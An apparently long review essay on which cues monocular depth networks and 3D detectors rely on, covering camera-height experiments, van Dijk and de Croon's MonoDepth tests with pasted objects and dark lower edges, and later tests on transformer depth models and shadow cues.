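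These cameras differ in focal length as well as height. The plain network did worst on Argoverse, where the camera is almost exactly as high as KITTI's, and correcting for focal length alone removed most of that error. On Waymo, which has the highest camera, the position formula helped more. Koledić and colleagues conclude that position generalises better than size except in rare cases. This slightly overstates their results, because when they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the network with the position formula had the lower average error in 13 of the 20 combinations and the one with the size formula in 7.

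The position formula gave smaller errors close to the car and far away, while the size formula did better in the middle range. Koledić and colleagues suspect that the position formula does better far away because it includes the horizon. Noise in the assumed height and pitch made the position-based network worse, as expected from the formula. Uneven ground did not hurt it noticeably more than the other network.

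This comparison helps engineers choose which formula to build in, but it is weaker evidence about which cues networks use without a built-in formula. The labels describe how each network's output is converted to a distance. A network with the focal-length correction could still use an object's row in the image too.

### Raising and lowering the camera

Delivery robots and trucks carry cameras much lower or higher than passenger cars do, and nearly all training data come from passenger cars. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how a change in camera height affects object detectors, here models that output a labelled three-dimensional box around each object, including its distance. They used the driving simulator CARLA to render the same streets from different heights. They trained a detector called GUP Net on 25,000 images from one height, then tested it on 5,000 images of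 another town, with the camera between 0.70 metres below and 0.76 metres above the training height.

The score is average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the real cars and reports fewer false ones. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the volume that the two cover together. GUP Net scored 53.82 at the camera height used in training, 9.46 with the camera lowered and 7.23 with it raised. Detectors trained and tested at the new heights scored 70.96 and 62.25, so the new views were not harder.

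To find the source of the errors, Kumar and colleagues replaced parts of GUP Net's output with the true values:

| True values supplied | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.46 | 53.82 | 7.23 |
| Length, width and height of the box | 10.32 | 56.24 | 7.20 |
| Sideways position | 15.95 | 62.21 | 12.74 |
| Depth | 34.82 | 69.99 | 39.03 |
| Position in all three directions | 65.44 | 82.36 | 80.70 |

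Correcting the depth helped more than correcting any other single value, but it recovered only part of the loss. Recovering the rest also required correcting the sideways and vertical positions. One likely reason is that a detector computes those positions from the depth, so they would still contain the old error if only the depth were corrected.

The average depth error was +0.53 metres with the camera lowered, +0.03 at the training height and −0.63 with the camera raised. The signs of these errors are consistent with a detector that uses an object's position in the image. Raising the camera moves the object's contact point with the ground farther below the horizon, where nearer objects would normally appear, so the detector underestimates the distance.

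But the average error is only about half a metre, far less than the position formula would produce. Kumar and colleagues' simulated data imitate nuScenes, a real dataset whose camera sits 1.51 metres above the ground. If the simulated camera started at that height, a system that kept using that height in the position formula would place an object 20 metres away at 13.3 metres after the camera rose and at 37 metres after it dropped. Positive and negative errors cancelling out can't explain the gap, because the formula would make every estimate too low after a rise and too high after a drop.

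GUP Net (Geometry Uncertainty Projection) must therefore rely heavily on something that stays the same when the camera moves up or down, and size is the obvious candidate. The network's design supports this, since it computes depth partly from an object's estimated height in metres and its height in pixels. Van Dijk and de Croon found that four depth networks ignore size, but their finding does not seem to extend to this detector.

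An average error of half a metre can destroy the score because a predicted box must overlap the true one by at least 70% to count as correct. For a car 4 metres long that points along the road, a depth error of 0.75 metres is enough to bring the overlap below 70%, even if the rest of the box is perfect. When Kumar and colleagues required only 50% overlap, the score still fell seriously, from 76.47 to about 41 at both extremes. But the stricter score exaggerates the detector's failure, because many of the boxes counted as wrong were roughly in the right place.

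A test on real images supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence about camera height. GUP Net, trained on nuScenes, scored 18.42 for detecting cars in that dataset at 50% overlap. It scored 0.02 on CODa, a set of campus recordings from a robot with its camera at 0.75 metres. The two datasets differ in much more than camera height, and the researchers attribute the very low scores to the general difference between them.

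### Two theorems about camera height

Kumar and colleagues also explain mathematically why the errors go in the direction they do. They compare a detector that learns to output depth directly, as most do, with one that calculates depth from the bottom centre of each box in the image, using the position formula and the correct new camera height. According to their theorems, raising the camera makes the first detector underestimate distance and the second overestimate it. They average the two estimates so that the errors offset each other.

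The theorem about direct prediction assumes that depth is a straight-line function of the row y_c where the object's centre appears:

Ẑ = Z_max − β(y_c − y_h)

with β a positive constant. If the camera rises by Δ metres, an object at distance Z moves down the image by fΔ/Z pixels, and the estimate falls by βfΔ/Z. The algebra is correct, and the direction matches the experiment. The weak point is the assumption. A detector that also used size would behave differently, and even one that used only position would have to learn a curve, not a straight line. The shape affects the prediction. On the straight-line model the error shrinks with distance, while a system that applies the position formula with an outdated height makes an error that grows with distance. Kumar and colleagues concede that critics may find the theorem over-idealised. In its defence, they cite the pasted-car experiment as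 proof that all depth estimators work by regression, which is more than a test of four networks can show.

The other theorem has a more basic problem. With the camera raised by Δ, the position formula becomes

Ẑ = (Y + Δ) / [(y_b − y_h)/f + Δ/Z]

where y_b is the row of the bottom centre before the camera moved, and Δ/Z accounts for its shift down the image. The proof drops Δ/Z on the grounds that the change in height is small compared with the distance. What remains is an overestimate of fΔ/(y_b − y_h), which on a flat road equals ΔZ/Y.

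Being small compared with the distance is not enough, though. The other term in the denominator, (y_b − y_h)/f, is equal to Y/Z, and that is small for the same reason. What matters is the ratio of the two terms, which is Δ/Y. For a camera that rises by 0.76 metres from 1.51 metres, the dropped term is half as large as the one the proof keeps. If it stays in, the result is

Ẑ = (Y + Δ) / (Y/Z + Δ/Z) = Z

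On a flat road, the formula gives the true distance from any camera height if the height and contact point are correct. The overestimate in the theorem comes entirely from the approximation.

The measured errors also show that the theorem can't be right about how large the errors are. For an object 20 metres away, it predicts an overestimate of about 10 metres with the raised camera and an underestimate of about 9 metres with the lowered one. Kumar and colleagues' detector that used only the position formula had average errors of +0.55 and −0.80 metres. These errors have the predicted signs but are less than a tenth of the predicted size.

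Since the formula and the height are correct, the measured trend probably comes from the row that the detector supplies. The detector estimates the bottom centre from the box's position and height in the image, plus a correction for perspective that it learned from a single camera height. More of a car's roof is visible from a higher viewpoint, so the correction may no longer fit.

With KITTI's focal length, an overestimate of 0.55 metres at a distance of 20 metres means that the detector placed the bottom centre about 2 pixels too high for the raised camera. An underestimate of 0.80 metres means that it placed the bottom centre about 1 pixel too low for the lowered camera. Both errors are towards the row where the object would have appeared at the training height, so a slight pull towards familiar positions would be enough to produce both the overestimate and the underestimate. Comparing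 the predicted bottom centres with the true ones, which the simulator contains, would test this explanation directly.

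## Does an obstacle need a dark edge beneath it to be detected?

A network that judges distance by an object's position in the image has to find where the object meets the road, which gives the distance, and the object's outline, which determines the pixels that should get that distance. In the second half of their study, van Dijk and de Croon examined how MonoDepth does this, but they did not run these tests on their other three networks. MonoDepth, as Godard and colleagues describe it, has 31 million adjustable weights and learned from 29,000 KITTI images, far fewer than the millions used to train a depth foundation model.

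### A fridge and a dog on the road

Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road in KITTI images to test whether MonoDepth could detect objects missing from its training data. MonoDepth detected a pasted car, but its depth map showed flat road where the fridge and the dog stood.

The map probably showed road there because MonoDepth expects a road by default. Van Dijk's doctoral thesis, *Visual Navigation for Tiny Drones* (2024), describes some early tests of this. When he gave the network a white image containing only a thin horizontal line, it produced a floor below the line and sky above it. When he turned a street photograph upside down, the network still estimated that the lower half was nearer, although that half now contained trees and sky. An obstacle therefore has to differ enough from the road to override this strong expectation.

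The network may not have missed the fridge completely. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (Mortimer and Wünsche, 2023) repeats the test and reports that MonoDepth detected part of the fridge's lower half.

These are single pictures, and a fridge differs from a car in colour, texture, shape and lower edge, so Van Dijk and de Croon tried to separate these differences.

### Colour and texture

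Their recolouring tests, which showed that MonoDepth depends little on hue, also included images in flat, unrealistic colours. The errors below are fractions of the true distance, averaged over whole images.

| Images | Relative error | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.124 | 84.1% |
| Greyscale | 0.130 | 83.1% |
| False colours, original brightness | 0.128 | 81.6% |
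| Flat, unrealistic colours | 0.192 | 71.4% |
| Flat colours, average of each object class | 0.244 | 69.1% |

Hue has little effect partly because of how the network was trained. Godard and colleagues randomly altered half of the training images, multiplying the brightness by between 0.5 and 2 and each colour channel by between 0.8 and 1.2, so the network gained little from relying on exact colours. The gap between 0.124 and 0.130 may not mean much, because van Dijk and de Croon copied the figure for unmodified images from the original MonoDepth paper.

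The network did worse on the textureless set with realistic colours than on the other textureless set. Van Dijk and de Croon took this as a sign that contrast between neighbouring regions, or bright and dark areas within objects, matters more than realistic colour. The network may have done worse because the average colour of many cars is a dull tone close to that of asphalt. But the test provides little evidence about obstacles, because the edits also removed texture from the road, buildings and trees, which fill most of the image and account for most of the error.

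### Which parts of a car matter

Van Dijk and de Croon erased parts of a car pasted into an image to see which parts MonoDepth needed to detect it. Removing the whole interior had almost no effect. With only the bottom and side edges left, the depth map was nearly the same as for a complete car. Without the bottom edge, the depth map showed two thin upright objects where the car's sides were. MonoDepth no longer detected the car when the side edges were missing. It therefore seems to rely on an outline, mainly at the bottom and sides, and to fill in the area between.

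Mortimer and Wünsche also reran this test, and one result doesn't fit the idea that the bottom edge is essential. When they showed MonoDepth only the inner section of the car, it still detected an obstacle, but placed it about 2 to 4 metres farther away than the full car. They suggest this happened because the lowest visible part of the car was higher in the image. The position formula supports their explanation. With KITTI's camera, the contact point of a car 10 metres away lies 119 pixels below the horizon. Cutting off the bottom 20 pixels leaves a lower edge at 99 pixels, which corresponds to 12 metres.

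Erasing the bottom of a car removes a dark area and raises the car's lowest visible edge, so either effect could cause a change in the depth map.

An obstacle doesn't need the outline of a car or another familiar object to be detected. In the first version of their paper, van Dijk and de Croon pasted in two triangles, one filled with car texture and one plain black, and MonoDepth detected both. In van Dijk's early tests, plain black rectangles also appeared as obstacles. Most of these shapes were black, so the tests don't show whether an obstacle needs to be dark to be detected.

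### Changing the edge's thickness and brightness

In the most informative experiment, Van Dijk and de Croon changed the bottom edge of a shape on the road, varying its brightness from black to white and its thickness up to 15 pixels. They repeated this on 60 background images in which the shape did not overlap any cars. For comparison, they used completely filled shapes and shapes with a realistic texture.

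They compared each estimate with the network's own estimate for the filled, realistically textured version:

error = |Z(edited shape) − Z(realistic shape)| / Z(realistic shape)

They found that:

- A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick gave an average error of less than 10%.
- Thinner or paler edges gave larger errors.
- A white edge failed, even though van Dijk and de Croon judged its contrast with the road to be similar.
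- A black edge gave a smaller error than an edge with realistic texture.
- Filling in the whole shape improved the estimate further. Van Dijk and de Croon suspect that an unfilled shape lets the background show through, and that the network can mistake edges in the background for the obstacle's outline.

An average distance error of 10% can come from modest errors on many obstacles or from a few complete misses. Suppose an obstacle is 10 metres away and its distance is measured at a point 60 pixels below the horizon, partway up the obstacle. Without the obstacle, the road visible at that point would be about 20 metres away. If the network misses the obstacle and reports the distance to the road, the error is about 100%. An average of 40% over 60 backgrounds could mean that the network placed every shape 40% too far away, or that it placed 36 correctly and missed 24. An average just below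 10% could include five complete misses. A detection rate for each kind of edge would distinguish these cases.

Comparing the network's estimate with the one it gave for the realistic version measures the effect of the edge, but not accuracy. If an object is 20 metres away, the network might estimate 22.5 metres for the realistic version and 24.7 for the black-edged one. By the experiment's measure, the error would be just under 10%, although the second estimate is almost 24% too high.

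The 13-pixel threshold also can't apply at every distance. With KITTI's focal length, a 20-centimetre gap under a car is about 14 pixels high at 10 metres, 7 at 20 metres and less than 4 at 40 metres. If MonoDepth always needed 13 dark pixels, it would miss many cars beyond about 11 metres, which would be hard to reconcile with its performance in the position experiments. The threshold more likely depends on the size and position of the test shape. A car's tyres and dark bumper may also add to the dark area.

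### Adding a shadow to the missed objects

Finally, van Dijk and de Croon painted a black shadow at the bottom of the fridge and the dog, and MonoDepth now detected both objects. This is a better comparison than the one between the fridge and the car because only the shadow changes, but it covers just two objects.

The depth map showed the fridge only up to the horizontal gap between its two doors. This fits the results from the car parts. The network seems to start at a dark lower edge and fill in the object upwards to the next horizontal edge, which it treats as the top. The shadow was enough for the network to detect an obstacle in roughly the right place, but the detected obstacle was too short.

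Mortimer and Wünsche report that in their rerun, MonoDepth detected part of the fridge without a shadow and more of it with one. This is a smaller effect than the one van Dijk and de Croon describe, where MonoDepth missed the fridge until it had a shadow.

### Darkness, contrast and shadow

These experiments involve darkness, contrast and shadow, which are easy to confuse. Darkness is how little light a patch sends to the camera. Contrast is how much the patch differs from its surroundings, so a patch much brighter than the road has high contrast, as does one much darker. A shadow is one physical cause of darkness, and others include black paint, fresh tar and a dark bumper.

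Van Dijk and de Croon changed their explanation as they collected more evidence. The first version of their paper, from May 2019, did not include the experiment on edge thickness and brightness, and it concluded that the network needed a strong edge where the object touches the ground. TU Delft's news article about that version also attributed the missed fridge to too little contrast with the road. In the conference version, after testing white edges, the researchers concluded that MonoDepth responds mainly to a dark colour rather than to contrast.

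The white edges are good evidence against the idea that any strong contrast will do. They were not a perfectly matched control, though, because how strongly black and white stand out depends on the road. Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues give brightness values for two of their own road scenes, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white:

| Scene | Open road | Difference from a black edge | Difference from a white edge |
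|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 106 | 106 | 149 |
| Sunny | 171 | 171 | 84 |

A white edge would stand out more than a black one on the cloudy road, but only half as much on the sunny road. These scenes come from a different camera, but KITTI's roads must vary too. A white fridge on a bright road may have had both too little contrast and no dark edge, so both explanations of the miss could be partly right.

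The experiment also doesn't show whether a network responds to any patch below a certain brightness or to any patch much darker than the asphalt just below it in the image. A black edge satisfies both conditions. To tell them apart, an experimenter could paste the same dark grey edge onto a sunlit road and onto a road in deep shade. The edge would be equally dark in both images but would contrast much less with the shaded road.

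Real shadows aren't completely black. In Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues' two scenes, the pixels their software kept as possible shadow averaged 35 and 46 out of 255, or about 0.14 and 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale that van Dijk and de Croon used. Van Dijk and de Croon's figure of less than 10% error applies to a painted edge with a value of 0. That edge was also uniform, whereas a real shadow can have a soft border, especially under a close vehicle in diffuse light. It would therefore be more accurate to say that MonoDepth responds to dark lower edges than that it recognises shadows. In KITTI, such an edge usually comes from the shadow under a car.

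### Is the dark edge really necessary?

On their conference poster, van Dijk and de Croon write, "Obstacles require a thick, dark bottom edge to be detected." In the paper, they make the more careful claim that detection of unfamiliar objects is unreliable and depends on factors such as a shadow. This claim fits the evidence better.

In these experiments, a dark lower edge strongly affected how one network, trained on KITTI, interpreted pasted shapes. The edge can be enough for the network to detect an obstacle even when the shape has no interior, and a white edge doesn't have the same effect. The shapes were tested on 60 backgrounds, so the result is unlikely to depend on one unusual street. The results for the fridge and the dog suggest that the network would also miss real objects without a dark lower edge, but two pasted pictures can't show how often.

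Some evidence also suggests that a dark edge is not strictly required. Mortimer and Wünsche got partial detections without the added shadow or the car's bottom edge. Godard and colleagues show that MonoDepth can estimate the depth of street signs and poles, which have no wide dark strip beneath them. The network must have learned other cues for these, such as their long vertical edges. It may need the dark strip mainly for wide objects standing on the road, nearly all of which were vehicles in its training data.

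The results also may not hold for other networks. SfMLearner, LKVOLearner and Semodepth may find obstacles differently from MonoDepth, even though they behaved similarly in the position experiments. Mortimer and Wünsche tested a newer network that detected the fridge with or without a shadow.

### Which real obstacles lack a dark edge?

Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues describe the light that reaches the road under a vehicle as a fraction δ of the skylight on the open road. This fraction depends on how high the vehicle's underside is. They chose 0.5 as a cautious upper limit and found that δ was well below it under cars and vans.

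A simple model shows how quickly δ grows as an object gets higher or narrower. For a long, flat underside of width w at height g, under an evenly grey sky, the fraction of skylight that reaches the road below its centre line is

δ = 1 − (w/2) / √((w/2)² + g²)

The dimensions in this table are illustrative. The last column, g/tan 15°, is how far sunlight reaches under the object from the side when the sun is 15 degrees above the horizon.

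| Object | Width | Height of underside | Skylight below the centre | Reach of low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8 m | 0.2 m | 2% | 0.7 m |
| High pickup truck | 1.8 m | 0.5 m | 13% | 1.9 m |
| Truck trailer | 2.5 m | 1.1 m | 25% | 4.1 m |
| Dog | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 65% | 1.5 m |

The road under a car is almost black, but a dog hardly darkens the road beneath it. The model underestimates the light under the dog because a dog's body is short, so light also enters from the front and back. Low sun from the side can light the full width of the road under a trailer or a high pickup, and the vehicle's shadow then falls on the road beside it.

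Raised objects cause a second problem for a network that estimates distance from an object's vertical position in the image. If a trailer's lower edge is 1.1 metres above the road, it appears much closer to the horizon than the road directly below it. Suppose a camera 1.65 metres high sees the trailer at 20 metres. If the network mistakes the lower edge for the point where the trailer meets the ground, the position formula gives a distance of 60 metres. The trailer's wheels touch the road at the correct distance, but they may be far to one side when the trailer is standing across the lane.

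When an object such as a mattress or a box lies flat on the road, any dark edge has to come from its own side or from its shadow on the road in front. Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues note that the upright side of a kerb receives only about half of the sky's light, so it is darker than the road but usually not as dark as the shadow under a vehicle. The side of a box would be similar. A black box could still have a dark lower edge, but the side of a white box facing the sun may be bright all the way down to the asphalt. A pale object lying flat would therefore be harder for MonoDepth to detect than a tyre of the same size.

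Artificial light can remove the dark area under an ordinary car too. According to Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues, a lamp on the ceiling of a tunnel may still leave a shadow under a vehicle, but a light near ground level can cast the shadow outside the area beneath the vehicle. A following car's headlights are low enough that they can shine under the car ahead. The KITTI recordings were all made in daylight, so van Dijk and de Croon's experiments don't show whether MonoDepth would still detect a car lit this way.

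## Do newer depth models still depend on shadows?

MonoDepth dates from 2016, and current depth models are much larger and learn from far more varied images. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (Mortimer and Wünsche, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on whether they also depend on dark lower edges. It repeats van Dijk and de Croon's tests on MonoDepth and on DPT (Dense Prediction Transformer), an early depth network built on the transformer design also used in language models.

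### The fridge test on a transformer

MonoDepth is a convolutional network. Each layer computes the value for a spot in the image from nearby pixels only, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image layer by layer. DPT divides the image into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Its attention layers can then combine information from any two patches, however far apart. The version Mortimer and Wünsche tested still uses a convolutional network, ResNet-50, for the first stage. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that DPT cut relative error by up to 28% compared with purely convolutional networks.

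| Test | MonoDepth | DPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge without a shadow | Detects part of the lower half | Detects it |
| Fridge with a painted shadow | Detects more of it | No noticeable change |
| Inner section of a car only | Places it 2 to 4 metres farther away than the full car | Same |
| Top edge of a car only | Struggles to detect it | Same |
| Image cropped to imitate pitch | Horizon in the depth map follows partly | Follows more closely |

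The fridge result suggests that a newer network can detect objects without the dark edge. But it comes from one pasted fridge, and because DPT already detected the fridge without a shadow, adding one could hardly improve detection. A pale, low object that DPT barely detects would be a better test of whether a shadow still helps.

DPT seems to use size to refine a distance estimate that still depends mainly on position. Mortimer and Wünsche conclude that DPT depends less than MonoDepth on the ground contact point, and that the size of a familiar object makes its estimates more accurate. But when they shrank a car without moving it, neither network increased its distance estimate enough. In the test with the inner section of the car, both networks placed the car farther away when its lowest visible edge was higher, which also suggests that DPT still relies on position.

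It's unclear whether DPT did better because of its architecture or its training. Its developers first trained it on MIX 6, a large collection of depth datasets recorded with different cameras, and then on KITTI. MonoDepth was trained only on KITTI, using stereo pairs instead of depth labels. Either difference could explain the fridge result. Attention might help a network separate an unfamiliar object from the road by comparing it with the whole scene. Training on many kinds of objects and surroundings could also make a network less dependent on a dark patch. The same two differences could explain why DPT handled pitch better, since assuming a fixed horizon would work poorly on a dataset with many cameras. Mortimer and Wünsche acknowledge that the data could be the deciding factor.

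Researchers could separate the effects of architecture and training data by training both architectures on both sets of images. If MonoDepth's architecture detected the fridge after training on MIX 6, varied data would be enough. If DPT missed it after training only on KITTI, the transformer architecture would not be enough. The existing result shows that a network can still detect an object with no dark patch beneath it after a final round of training on KITTI.

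### A rendered test with the sun overhead

Another test changed the position of the sun. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents 10,413 rendered street images for testing how networks cope with bad weather and unfamiliar objects. Two of its test sets contain only familiar objects in normal weather. One has 551 ordinary images, and the other has 102 images with the sun directly overhead. The paper also describes the second set as having "no shadow".

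They trained NeWCRFs, a transformer-based depth network that was then among the best on KITTI, on 3,420 of MUAD's images with measured depth. They also trained DIFFNet, which learns from stereo pairs as MonoDepth does. The two main error measures are

relative error = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − yᵢ*| / yᵢ*

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − yᵢ*)²]

where yᵢ is the predicted distance at a pixel, yᵢ* the true one, and n the number of pixels. RMSE stands for root mean square error and is in metres.

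| Network and measure | Ordinary images | Sun overhead |
|---|---|---|
| NeWCRFs, relative error | 0.114 | 0.090 |
| NeWCRFs, RMSE | 3.357 | 3.646 |
| NeWCRFs, pixels within a factor of 1.25 | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| DIFFNet, relative error | 0.365 | 0.174 |
| DIFFNet, RMSE | 5.646 | 5.875 |
| DIFFNet, pixels within a factor of 1.25 | 63.8% | 69.3% |

In the supplement, Franchi and colleagues say their DIFFNet results do not seem to confirm the claim, which they cite from van Dijk and de Croon, that networks trained on stereo pairs are sensitive to object shadows. They believe that networks learn depth without necessarily paying much attention to shadows, and that shadows therefore do not affect DIFFNet's performance.

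This argument is partly reasonable, because a network that needed long cast shadows to judge distance should do worse without them, and both networks did better by two of the three measures. But the figures don't support the claim that shadows have no impact. DIFFNet's relative error fell by more than half, so either long shadows had been causing errors or the two sets differ in some other way.

The results also provide little evidence about the dark patch under a car, because an overhead sun leaves it in place. No sunlight reaches under the car from the side, and the road around it is brightly lit. A network that could detect cars only by their contact shadows would still detect them in these images. An overhead sun would remove the shadow of a fridge or a box standing flush on the road, but neither test set contains such unfamiliar objects. MUAD does have a set with cows, bears, food stands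 and garbage bags, which could be a useful starting point if someone rendered it again with the sun overhead.

The researchers also did not render the same scenes under both sun positions, so the two sets may differ in traffic, street layout or distance to the buildings. The error measures give some evidence that they do. An error of 1 metre at 10 metres and an error of 6 metres at 60 metres both count as 10% in the relative error, but the second adds 36 times as much to the sum of squares in the RMSE. If the overhead-sun images show more distant scenery, the RMSE could rise while the relative error falls, even if shadows have no effect.

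Night images, which Franchi and colleagues say make up a third of every test set, also complicate the comparison. If that includes the overhead-sun set, a third of its images presumably have no sun. If it doesn't, the comparison is between daytime images and a mixture of day and night. Three other versions of NeWCRFs, which also estimate how uncertain each prediction is, showed the same fall in relative error and rise in RMSE. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training, but all the versions used the same images, so any mismatch between the sets would affect them equally.

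A few pixels can also dominate the relative error. In moderately bad weather, NeWCRFs had a relative error of 0.147 on images with familiar objects and 2.637 on images that included unfamiliar ones. Yet the RMSE fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.8 metres, and the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance dropped only from 79% to 71%. A small number of very large errors, probably on nearby surfaces, must account for most of the increase in relative error.

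A missed obstacle, however, would affect the average even less than on KITTI, because MUAD's images have about 2.1 million pixels. If a network missed a 40-by-40-pixel obstacle and predicted twice the true distance there, the relative error for that image would rise by about 0.0008. The gap between the two sets for NeWCRFs is 0.024, or about 30 such misses in every image. Even a perfectly paired comparison would need to count detected objects to show whether any had disappeared.

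### Can the models match shadows to objects?

Danier and colleagues looked for information about shadows inside the models instead of changing the shadows. Each example in the shadow-matching task of DepthCues contains a photograph and the outlines of one object and one shadow, which may or may not belong to that object.

Danier and colleagues averaged the model's internal features over the object and over the shadow, subtracted one average from the other, and trained the probe, a small add-on network, to answer from the difference alone. They used a separate validation set to choose the best layer of each model, repeated the training five times and tested on 860 examples. Guessing would score 50%.

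The table shows seven of the 20 models. For the last column, another simple add-on predicts depth in indoor photographs from each model's features. The column gives the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Model | What it learned to do | Shadow matching | Indoor depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | Estimate depth | 84.7% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | Represent images without labels | 84.0% | 87.8% |
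| DeiT | Classify images | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| CroCo | Complete a view using a second view | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| ViT | Classify images | 74.4% | 70.7% |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Classify images | 61.9% | 70.3% |

Depth Anything V2 scored highest on this task as well as overall. Its lead over DINOv2 is too small to mean much, since a score based on 860 examples has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The lowest score was 61%.

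That near-tie is informative, though, because Depth Anything V2 builds on DINOv2, which learned without any depth labels. Most of the shadow information was probably there before the model learned to estimate depth, so finding it in Depth Anything V2 is weak evidence that depth training used it.

DepthCues also allows a comparison of architectures, which the DPT experiment did not. ViT, DeiT and ConvNeXt all learned to classify the same images, but ViT and DeiT are transformers and ConvNeXt is convolutional. The two transformers scored 12 to 18 points higher than ConvNeXt at matching shadows, so architecture or some other detail of training can make a large difference even when the images are the same. However, ViT and ConvNeXt did almost equally well on indoor depth, so ViT's more accessible shadow information gave it no clear advantage there.

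The correlation between cue scores and depth estimation across the 20 models doesn't isolate the role of shadows, because a model with better features may do better at many spatial tasks. Danier and colleagues found that cue scores correlated only weakly with image classification, so the correlation with depth doesn't just reflect some models being better at everything. They also trained DINOv2 on the cue tasks. Its indoor depth accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.5% when they combined the new features with the original ones, but fell to 87.1% with the new features alone. They trained on all six cues together, so the small gain can't be attributed to shadows specifically.

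A high score also doesn't show that a model relies on shadows to find obstacles, because the probe itself computes part of the answer. When Danier and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which can only add up weighted features, Depth Anything V2 and DINOv2 scored close to chance on shadow matching. The features contained the information, but extracting the answer took another stage of computation. It is unknown whether the later layers of a depth model carry out a similar computation.

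The second is that a model could use information about shadows to discount them. A network that recognizes a dark area as the shadow of a tree beside the road is less likely to report an obstacle there. Such a network might score well on shadow matching and still detect a fridge that has no shadow. Danier and colleagues write only that models may use these cues to estimate depth.

### Tests of current depth models

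No one appears to have published a repeat of the fridge test on Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro or another current depth foundation model. Since 2025, researchers have tested which cues these models use, but not by removing the contact shadow from an obstacle on a road.

The most relevant of these tests is by Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*. They rendered scenes with five objects of the same kind, one of which differs from the others in size and distance. They placed the camera so that all five look the same size and nothing shows which one is nearer or farther. They then added one cue at a time. For example, they raised the camera so that an object's height in the image indicated its distance, or added a directional light so that near objects cast shadows on far ones.

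They mainly tested 12 models that handle both images and text, none of which did significantly better than chance. For comparison, they ran the smallest version of Depth Anything V2 on the same images. They took the median predicted depth inside each object's outline and checked whether the odd one out was on the correct side of the others, which guessing would get right half the time.

| Cue added | Correct depth order, Depth Anything V2 Small |
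|---|---|
| Height in the image | 99.4% |
| Relative size | 90.8% |
| Familiar size | 59.0% |
| Haze | 58.5% |
| Focus blur | 55.7% |
| Texture gradient | 54.3% |
| Light and shadow | 51.2% |
| Occlusion | 47.0% |
| None | 51.8% |

A difference in cues may explain why Depth Anything V2 scored high on relative size when the four networks in the 2019 experiment did not respond to a change in a car's size. In the 2019 experiment, the point where the car touched the road was still visible, and its position indicated an unchanged distance. Here, size was the only cue, and the model could compare the object with four others of the same shape. Depth Anything V2 may use size mainly when position doesn't indicate distance.

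With shadows alone, the model did no better than with no cue at all. This is good evidence that it couldn't work out the order of these objects from the shadows they cast on one another. It isn't evidence about contact shadows, the dark patches beneath objects, because the ground is out of view in the images that test shadows alone. Liu and colleagues explain that showing the ground would require placing the camera above it, which would add height in the image as another cue.

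The low scores may also be partly due to the artificial scenes. The model did no better than chance with occlusion, even though an object that partly hides another must be nearer. On 99 real photographs, each intended to contain a single cue, it was right 96% of the time on average. Perhaps it can use more cues in real scenes than in rendered ones, or perhaps the photographs contain other cues that the researchers failed to remove. There is some support for the second explanation, because the model was right in 67% of the real photographs that were supposed to contain no cue, although there were only 16 of them.

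These scenes nevertheless isolate cues much better than DepthCues does. Liu and colleagues examined 100 images from DepthCues and found that occlusion, height in the image, relative size and linear perspective each appeared in 60 to 80% of them. The other five cues they looked for, including light and shadow, each appeared in fewer than 10%. A correlation between scores on such images can't show which cue a model uses.

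Nugent and colleagues tested depth models under lighting changes that included strong shadows, and report that the models were still very robust to them. On their instability measure, where lower is better, MiDaS scored 0.25, Depth Anything 0.15 and Depth Anything V2 0.13. Newer models therefore seem less sensitive to lighting. But because the test rescaled each prediction to fit the object, it can't show whether a model would merge an obstacle with the road.

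Two other recent studies leave shadows out. Zou and Marttinen rendered scenes that vary apparent size and vertical position. Ali and colleagues sorted the indoor errors of eight depth models by likely cause, but had no category for shadows. Their poor-lighting category covered 744 of the 6,325 regions where the smallest Depth Anything V2 model failed. They assigned it with a hand-written rule because no labelled data existed to check it against. Such labels need testing, because when five people judged 300 of the failures without seeing the software's labels, those labels matched their consensus no more often than expected by chance.

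Repeating the fridge test on these models would take little new work. Ali and colleagues ran all eight from public downloads, and van Dijk and de Croon's code is available. Models that predict only relative depth would also work, because the basic question is whether the fridge appears nearer than the road behind it, not how many metres away it is. Researchers could paste the fridge, with and without a contact shadow, onto the 60 backgrounds of the original edge experiment and measure how often each model misses the fridge when the shadow is missing.

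## Do object detectors also use shadows and surroundings?

Unlike a depth network, an object detector reports only the kinds of object that appear in its training labels. If those are vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, it will normally not report a fridge on the road, with or without a shadow, so the fridge test would reveal little about whether it uses shadows. A better test would be to erase the shadow under a car and count how often the detector then misses the car. There appears to be no published test of this kind for a modern detector on road images, so the evidence is less direct for detectors than for depth networks.

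### Detectors that searched for shadows on purpose

Engineers used the dark area under a car to detect vehicles long before neural networks could learn to use it. Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues trace the idea to a 1993 paper by Mori and Charkari, who set fixed brightness ranges for the road and the shadow, with one pair for sunny days and another for overcast days. Because asphalt varies in brightness, ranges measured on one road could be wrong for another.

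In 1998, Tzomakas and von Seelen of Ruhr University Bochum replaced the fixed ranges with the rule described earlier, which sets the threshold three standard deviations below the average brightness of the open road. They defined the open road as the lowest central region of the image enclosed by edges. They then kept every edge whose upper side was darker than the threshold as the possible bottom of a vehicle.

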